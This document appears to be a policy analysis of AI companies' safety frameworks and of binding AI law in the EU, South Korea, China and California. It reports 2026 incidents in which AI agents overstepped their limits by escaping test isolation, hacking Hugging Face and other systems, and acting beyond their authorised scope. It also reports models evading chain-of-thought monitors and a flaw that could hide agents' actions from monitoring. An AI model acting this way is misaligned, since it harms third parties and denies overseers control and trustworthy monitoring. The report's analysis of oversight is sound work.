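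Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave his personal view in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from hard commitments. He pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key promises if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair defence against a charge of bad faith, but it also means the old pledge never gave the public as much assurance as it appeared to.

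Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is that if a careful company stops and a careless one carries on, the careless one may end up building the most powerful models. This is a serious concern, but as a reason for dropping the pledge it would apply in almost any situation where the pledge mattered, because a company that has to pause will usually have competitors that don't. Anthropic wrote that it was changing the policy before it reached the higher levels, so it dropped the pledge before it had to face the consequences of keeping it.

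In return, Anthropic promised to disclose more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company recommends to the whole industry from its own plans, which it sets out in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets rather than hard commitments, and says it will openly grade its progress. It will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and in some circumstances outside experts must review the report with few or no redactions. When Anthropic announced this, its models did not yet require such a review.

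Anthropic has kept revising the policy, and by 8 July 2026 it had reached version 3.4, the fifth version in less than five months. It keeps a public list of versions, which makes the changes easier to follow. Frequent revision can be sensible when the technology changes this fast. In 2023 Anthropic's models were mostly used for conversation, and by 2026 they could browse the web, run code and use computers.

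Google DeepMind also wrote, in the February 2025 version of its framework, that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. By early 2026, all three companies had said in some form that they might do less if their competitors did.

### Safeguards switched on at thresholds

The frameworks made companies add protections. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, although it was not certain that a model had crossed the threshold that required them. The safeguards are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers, which are programs that check users' prompts and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic later wrote that its framework had given it an incentive to build stronger safeguards, and that the cost had been reasonable.

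In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI also set out the extra safeguards, tests and security controls it was preparing. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an early warning for cybersecurity but had not reached the critical level.

These effects are real, but they required fairly little sacrifice from the companies. All three still released their models, and a safeguard that prevents a scandal over bioweapons also protects the business. A company might have installed many of these safeguards without a framework.

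One of Anthropic's safeguards also had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported, citing the company's August 2026 Risk Report, that the blocking classifiers had not covered conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the danger may have been modest, but for eleven months outsiders had good reason to believe that the safeguards were working. Anthropic disclosed the gap in one of the reports that version 3.0 had introduced, so the promise of more disclosure did produce something useful. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

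### The incidents of 2026

In the most serious known incident, between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were being tested on hacking exercises, which they were supposed to do in isolation from the internet and from each other. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought they had mainly been trying to work out how the test was scored.

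Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. It stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and restarted them one by one under tighter controls. OpenAI wrote afterwards that it would have to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks, including by "pacing capabilities when needed".

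Anthropic then looked for similar cases in its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed these to a mistake in the set-up of an outside company's test environment, which had left the models connected to the internet. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing. In this case the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of actions that nobody had authorised.

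According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest of Anthropic's three incidents took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Casar's office concluded that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The dates support this inference, though it comes from a critic.

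Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. When the pause ended, ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company was moving 150 product engineers mainly to security work and planned an independent review by METR. Anthropic later admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It added tests for the behaviour, but still found it hard to identify the most worrying conduct in advance.

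OpenAI had another escape on 20 September, when a research model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of that activity may have been trivial, but the number makes it hard to dismiss the Hugging Face incident as an isolated event.

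The companies had designed their frameworks mainly for product releases, but these incidents happened during training and testing. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but the agents were running without them.

To find out how dangerous a model could be in the wrong hands, a company has to test it without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for testing a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. This is good practice for measuring danger, but the test itself becomes dangerous if its environment is not secure.

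OpenAI warned in its 2025 framework that a model able to get around its isolation or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. But the strictest protections during development applied only to models rated Critical, and OpenAI had not yet given any model that rating when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Astra

The best evidence that a framework restrained a company is OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after several days of tests it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused all internal work with the model that did not meet new security requirements. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right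 safeguards. A White House official said that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. The model had discovered unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also judged its safeguards good enough for release, and began releasing Astra two days later. At first it offered the most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers, with plans to extend them to more people working on defence. It expected Astra's safeguards to sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

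OpenAI defined the threshold in April 2025 and kept the definition when a valuable product crossed it sixteen months later. It explained the delay at the time, and it gave up some sales by limiting access. The episode therefore shows, at least to some extent, that a rule can make a company forgo something it wanted.

It is harder to say how much OpenAI gave up. Only 27 days passed between its first warning and the release, and it had not announced a release date that outsiders could use to measure the delay. The framework also let OpenAI decide when the safeguards were sufficient. In tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, which OpenAI's other safeguards would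 have to stop.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed another weakness. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information there, and it evaded the monitors in some tests that pushed it to do so. The company said that Astra was also less likely to break security rules. OpenAI alone decided whether to release the model, a question on which reasonable people could disagree.

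It is also unclear whether OpenAI fully followed its framework. The rule for Critical models required it to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. This complied with the rule if those controls met the Critical standard, but if they were a stopgap, OpenAI should arguably have stopped all development. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it announced the rewrite on 18 August, eleven days after its first warning about Astra. Its posts of 1 and 3 September do not mention a new version.

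### Did the pauses come from the frameworks?

The pauses and withheld releases had several different causes.

| Action | What prompted it | What the company's framework required |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic switches on ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | A model close to a weapons threshold | The safeguards, if the model had crossed the threshold |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks, summer 2026 | Hugging Face, and possibly Astra | A review of failing safeguards, but no pause |
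| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra, August 2026 | The Critical threshold | A halt until it had specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic pauses external tests and riskier training, August 2026 | Its own incidents | No general pause pledge remained |
| OpenAI stops training its most capable models for 11 days, September 2026 | An escape during training | A review of failing safeguards, but no pause |
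| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Reported failures in internal tests | Unclear |

OpenAI's two-week pause is the most disputed case. The company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) connected the pause with the incident. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI maintained its new measures were part of a wider tightening of standards.

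OpenAI later described the pause as lasting "for two weeks after" the Hugging Face incident, which suggests that the incident was a bigger reason for it than Astra. If the two weeks began when OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, they were over by 3 August, a few days before it reached its conclusion about Astra. Neither post gives the dates of the pause. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, probably more because of Astra than the incident.

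In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, yet that summer it paused some of its work after its own incidents. Evidently a company doesn't need a framework to stop after its models have broken into other people's computers, because it also has customers, lawsuits and officials to worry about. Members of Congress were already asking questions. California had required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January, so the frameworks were no longer purely voluntary. In May, OpenAI had published a separate document explaining how its practices fitted the laws of California and the European Union.

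Companies also sometimes suspended use of a model before anything had gone badly wrong outside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the company suspended internal access to a model built for very long tasks after it behaved in unwanted ways that the tests before deployment had missed. This was sensible, but it happened because employees noticed a problem in use, not because the model crossed a threshold in the framework.

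The September pause followed the same pattern. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training on 1 October. It also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's safety policy. OpenAI might have found the same flaws earlier if its framework had required such a test before training began.

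GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger case of restraint because OpenAI held back the whole model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope and that OpenAI had dropped plans for an October release. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it had held the model back to meet its "safety standards", but did not link the decision to a threshold in its Preparedness Framework. A model that ignores instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI may have had commercial as well as safety reasons for holding it back.

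The November post describes stricter rules than the 2025 framework. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, monitors all internal use that involves tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it is released to the public. But the post says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Foundation's committee.

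Outsiders mostly could not tell whether a framework or an incident had caused a pause. They knew about the pauses mainly from the companies' announcements, and they relied on the same announcements for the reasons. The internal reports that would settle the question, such as OpenAI's Capabilities Reports and its safety group's advice, are not public in full. Outsiders can compare dates and the wording of the rules, which works fairly well for Astra but badly for almost everything else.

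Independent reviewers can learn much more when a company gives them access to its internal systems. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, piloted a review of OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The early frameworks lacked this kind of check, though the review took place because OpenAI agreed to it.

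In late November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the September pause had hurt OpenAI's competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They proposed that developers agree on common thresholds and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one, so that careful companies would not fall behind. Anthropic had made much the same argument in February, when it gave up its promise to pause alone. Both companies' training pauses in 2026 lasted days or weeks, and neither company has had to show that it would stop for a year while a rival kept going.

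## How did the European Union come to pass binding rules?

By 2026 the European Union had a law that could impose common rules even on companies that would never agree to the shared thresholds Altman and Brockman proposed. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. But the EU had started with voluntary guidelines, and as late as November 2023 its three largest countries wanted the developers of such models to regulate themselves.

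### From guidelines to a proposal

In June 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and other organisations to advise it on AI. In April 2019 they published ethics guidelines with seven requirements, including human oversight, technical safety and accountability, and a checklist that developers could use to assess themselves. Both were voluntary. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, thought the guidelines were the best available anywhere, but he called the exercise "ethics washing" because he thought industry had too much influence and the group had dropped its "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow.

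More than 350 organisations tested the checklist, and their feedback supported the case for law. The Commission reported in a White Paper of February 2020 that existing law already covered some of the seven requirements, but in many industries did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. In 2018 the House of Lords committee had imagined much the same path from voluntary code to statute.

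Politics probably mattered at least as much as the feedback. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, before she became Commission president and before the organisations had finished testing the checklist.

The Commission then asked the public about the White Paper and received 1,215 responses. About 42 per cent wanted a new regulatory framework, another 33 per cent thought existing law might need changes, and only 3 per cent considered existing law fully sufficient. People who answer such consultations are not a representative sample, as the White House's 2016 exercise also showed.

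In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act. In its impact assessment, the Commission had compared several options, including a voluntary label for trustworthy AI, and preferred binding rules for risky uses. The proposal banned a few practices and set detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control access to education. It left most other AI to voluntary codes of conduct. Because a company's duties depended on what its system was for, the proposal dealt fairly well with the objection AI100 had raised in 2016 to regulating AI in general.

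That approach did not suit a model with no particular purpose. A draft circulated among the member states in late 2021 largely exempted general-purpose AI, but a later draft included it. The governments, which negotiate in the Council, settled their position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and left the detailed duties for later. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties on the developers of foundation models, including risk assessment and testing. The governments had begun discussing the question before ChatGPT made it urgent.

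### The proposal for self-regulation

The Parliament and the Council had to agree on a single text. By October 2023 their negotiators were moving towards tiered rules, with the strictest for the most powerful models. On 10 November representatives of France, Germany and Italy objected to any binding rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's officials walked out of the meeting.

About a week later the three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper. Reuters, which had seen it, reported that they supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that the rules would be voluntary but would bind any company that signed up. Developers would also have to publish model cards. The governments proposed no penalties at first but left open a system of sanctions if companies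 broke the code.

This came closer than anything said in 2016 to asking a legislature to rely on self-regulation instead of AI safety law, but it was more limited than the full forecast. The three governments accepted the rest of the AI Act, and according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), they wanted the codes for an interim period in place of untested norms. They opposed binding rules for foundation models only for the time being and promised to reconsider.

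They had two main arguments. One was that the Act should regulate the use of AI because the risks lie there "rather than in the technology itself", in the words of the paper quoted by TechInformed. The other was that strict rules would hold back European developers, which were much smaller than their American competitors. But they did not want to exempt small developers from the code, because they thought customers might then trust European models less.

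A serious weakness of regulating only uses is that small companies would be responsible for faults that only the model's developer could fix. A company that builds a legal or medical product on someone else's model usually can't inspect the training data, test the model for knowledge of weapons or retrain it. Some associations of smaller businesses opposed the three governments for this reason, so European companies did not all have the same interest in self-regulation.

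The governments also had national companies to protect. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany lobbied against binding rules, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and held shares in it. Wanting Europe to have its own AI developers is reasonable, but it doesn't show that they would act safely enough without law. Mistral later missed the Seoul deadline without any apparent penalty, roughly as a code without sanctions would have allowed.

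News of the three governments' paper also came at a bad time for them, on the weekend when OpenAI's board was trying to replace Sam Altman. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the drama showed why Europe could not rely on voluntary agreements. A dispute at one company proves little about codes of conduct, but OpenAI was the best-known developer of the models in question, and for a few days nobody knew who would run it.

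Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after about 36 hours of talks over three days. They rejected self-regulation as a substitute for binding rules and imposed duties on all developers of general-purpose models, with additional duties for the most powerful models. The Parliament had refused to give up these duties, and both sides wanted to finish before the European elections in June 2024.

The Council's voting rules also limited the three governments. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half of the EU's population, but blocking a law in the Council takes at least four countries. Even with a fourth, they would have risked losing the whole Act over one part of it. In February 2024 all 27 governments approved the text. The Parliament passed it in March by 523 votes to 46, and it entered into force on 1 August.

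The three governments got some of what they wanted. The stricter duties apply to few models, and many open-source models are exempt from some of the basic duties. Developers can use a code to show that they comply, but the code does not replace their legal duties.

### What developers must do

Since 2 August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). These duties may help with safety, but the copyright policy and the training summary mainly serve other interests.

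The part of the Act that clearly counts as AI safety law applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). Developers often estimate this number by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the model's learned numbers) and by the number of training tokens (pieces of text). A model with 100 billion parameters would take about 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, just below the threshold, and about 1.2 × 10^25 to train on 20 trillion, which is above it.

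A model trained with slightly more computing power than the AI Act's threshold is unlikely to be much more dangerous than one trained with slightly less. Better training methods can also produce the same abilities with less computing power, so a fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time. But a developer can work out in advance whether its model will cross the threshold, which it could not do if the law referred only to "dangerous" models. The Act also lets the developer argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and lets the European Commission classify a model below the threshold as posing such a risk.

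According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, developers of models with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, which includes attacking it to find dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing it;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on from cyberattack.

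The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks that include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission also includes manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, so the category is wider than catastrophic risk as defined in California's Senate Bill 53. A developer does not need a licence to release a model, but it can be fined for failing to assess and reduce these risks.

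### The code of practice

The Act states these duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, explains in detail how to meet them. This is co-regulation, although companies had less control over the text than that word may suggest. The Commission appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting, and about 1,000 people and organisations could comment on successive drafts. Developers also had their own workshops with the drafters, which campaigners criticised as privileged access.

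The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. It draws on companies' own frameworks, but its requirements are more specific than anything in the White House commitments. It requires developers to write a framework, define the levels of risk they will accept, and send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, a part of the Commission, before release. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

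Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He may have been right about some details, since the code is much more specific than the Act. But Meta still has to obey the Act, whereas Baidu had no further obligations to the Partnership on AI after leaving it.

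Signing the code mainly changes how a company proves that it complies with the Act. A signatory can point to the code, while a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission by other adequate means that it meets the same duties. The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. It must also consider their commitments under the code when it sets a fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The code has no penalty of its own, so any fine is for breaking the Act.

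Most of the relevant developers signed (European Commission, 2026). This doesn't show that they would have accepted the same terms without a law. Several had already made similar promises at Seoul, but without the risk of a fine.

### Powers and fines

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that from 2 August 2026 the Commission could investigate developers, order corrections and impose fines. It can demand documents and access a model to test it. If necessary, it can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. No government body had such powers over OpenAI or Google when they made their promises in 2023.

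The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

| Turnover in the previous year | 3 per cent of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
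| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

These are upper limits. Before fining a company, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently, and must let it respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The limit depends on the previous year's turnover, so it is less severe for a company that is growing fast. If turnover triples from €20 billion to €60 billion, a fine of €600 million is 1 per cent of the new figure. An order to withdraw a model from the EU would probably be a more serious threat to a large developer.

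The Commission said it would still prefer technical discussions with developers and would use these powers where discussions were not enough. This approach is sensible while both sides are learning how to test new models, but it may also reflect limited resources. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

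### The Omnibus

Just before enforcement began, the EU postponed another large part of the Act. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Those rules had been due in August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material.

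The delay came partly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, had also called in July 2025 for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and those for general-purpose models.

The Omnibus gave those pressing for changes much of what they wanted on high-risk systems, but it did not delay enforcement against model developers. The EU was willing to weaken or postpone AI regulation under pressure, but the Omnibus does not show that it had changed its mind about safety law for the most powerful models. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face before the Omnibus took effect.

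### The first investigations

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Many of the requests concerned copyright and training data. Others asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office can test the models itself.

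OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their hacking incidents before announcing them, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also handed over documents voluntarily. But the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The exchange shows how a regulator can add to voluntary disclosure without fining anyone, because the companies no longer decided alone how much to disclose.

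*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) recounts that the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

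Formal proceedings would have to settle whether the Act covers these incidents. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the companies' tests. But Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. It may also matter whether a company was already selling the model involved when the incident happened.

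The exemption makes sense for a university laboratory training a small experimental model, but much less for hundreds of agents that can break into another company's systems, because the victims suffer the same harm whether or not the model is on sale. If the lawyers are right, the Act has much the same gap as the companies' own frameworks, which also focused on releases.

Enforcement also depends heavily on what companies report about themselves. In November several civil-society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about their computing power and test results. Companies have a reason to be honest that they did not have under the voluntary commitments, because the Commission can fine them for a false answer if it detects one.

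### South Korea and China

South Korea also passed a general AI law, while China regulated particular kinds of AI service. Some other governments relied more on soft law. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties for developers, and Britain has no statute on frontier AI.

| | Main trigger for the rules | What the company must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Training compute above 10^25 operations, or designation | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents and secure the model | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million; possible withdrawal |
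| South Korea | Training compute of at least 10^26 operations, with other conditions | Assess and reduce risks, and monitor and respond to accidents | Up to 30 million won for ignoring a corrective order |
| China | A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Assess security and file details with the authorities | Suspension of the service and penalties under other laws |

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. Its duties for very large models fit the definition of AI safety law, but they start at ten times the EU's compute threshold. A fine of 30 million won is about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large developer would hardly notice that amount, but it might still obey an official order because it wants to protect its business in the country.

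China introduced binding rules before the European Union did. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023, after rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Under the Interim Measures, providers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. In part of the testing, described in a technical document of February 2024, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of acceptable ones.

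The forbidden subjects include threats to state power and to national unity, as well as discrimination and other unlawful content. China's system shows that a government can require tests before a model reaches the public. But it is poor evidence against the forecast, because most of it is content control rather than AI safety law, and because the Chinese government had never proposed to leave political content to companies' own judgement. Chinese experts did address weapons and loss of control in a national governance framework published in September 2024, but it was not legally binding.

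## How did California and other US states come to regulate frontier AI?

The United States had no federal counterpart to the AI Act, so its first binding rules for frontier developers came from the states. California mattered most because it was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, according to its governor, Gavin Newsom. Newsom vetoed an ambitious safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in 2025.

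### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. He thought legislators tended to wait for technology to do harm before acting. "Let's just get out ahead of it," he said, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. From 2026 it would also have needed an outside audit every year.

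If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have fined the developer up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that its safeguards mostly amounted to "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it". This fairly describes the safety protocol, but the bill also required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. A court could therefore have found a company's policy inadequate even if the company had followed it.

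The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, and so did Elon Musk. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several of California's Democratic members of Congress. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry.

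Few prominent opponents of the bill argued that voluntary commitments were enough. OpenAI wanted the federal government to make the rules, to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Meta worried about the bill's effect on developers who release their models openly and cannot control how others use them. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, thought the bill would hurt universities and small companies. Someone could have held any of these objections, to state laws in general or to this bill, and still have thought the companies' promises inadequate. OpenAI, Google and Meta had also signed the White House commitments as a stopgap until regulation came, so it would have been awkward for them to argue that the commitments made regulation unnecessary.

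### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also thought it was too strict, because it applied the same standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

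The first objection is a weak reason for a veto, because without the bill no model, large or small, had to meet any safety standard. The second resembles AI100's argument for regulating each use of AI separately, and both arguments are equally poor fits for general-purpose models.

Newsom's veto message did not defend self-regulation. In it he disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve", and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe and that consequences for bad actors had to be "clear and enforceable". His examples of useful work already under way were the US AI Safety Institute and his own state agencies, not the companies' commitments. California had no AI safety law for a year after the veto, but this is poor evidence for the forecast that self-regulation would make one unnecessary, because Newsom thought a law was needed and rejected only this bill. The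 message does not show how much the lobbying influenced him.

Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. He added that the laboratories' commitments were admirable, but that voluntary commitments were unenforceable and rarely worked out well for the public.

### From the expert report to SB 53

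Newsom asked a group of experts to propose workable rules. Li, a critic of SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders and so had considerable influence over what replaced the bill. The group published its final report in June 2025, recommending more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and third-party assessments. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report's emphasis on transparency and reporting may have encouraged Wiener to try again. In July, he rewrote Senate Bill 53, until then a narrower bill, to include many of the group's recommendations.

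Companies were less hostile this time. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, although several trade associations opposed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, so a voluntary agreement could have satisfied a legal duty. The final law's exception is much narrower. California may accept compliance with federal incident-reporting standards, but only if they are at least roughly as strict as its own, and a company that chooses this route and then fails to meet the federal standards breaks California law.

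Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. He presented it as a model for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

SB 53 still identifies models by computing power, which Newsom had criticised in 2024. It differs from the 2024 bill mainly in requiring less: it has no general duty of reasonable care, no ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audit. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, which partly addresses Newsom's complaint that fixed rules would fall behind the technology.

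### What SB 53 requires

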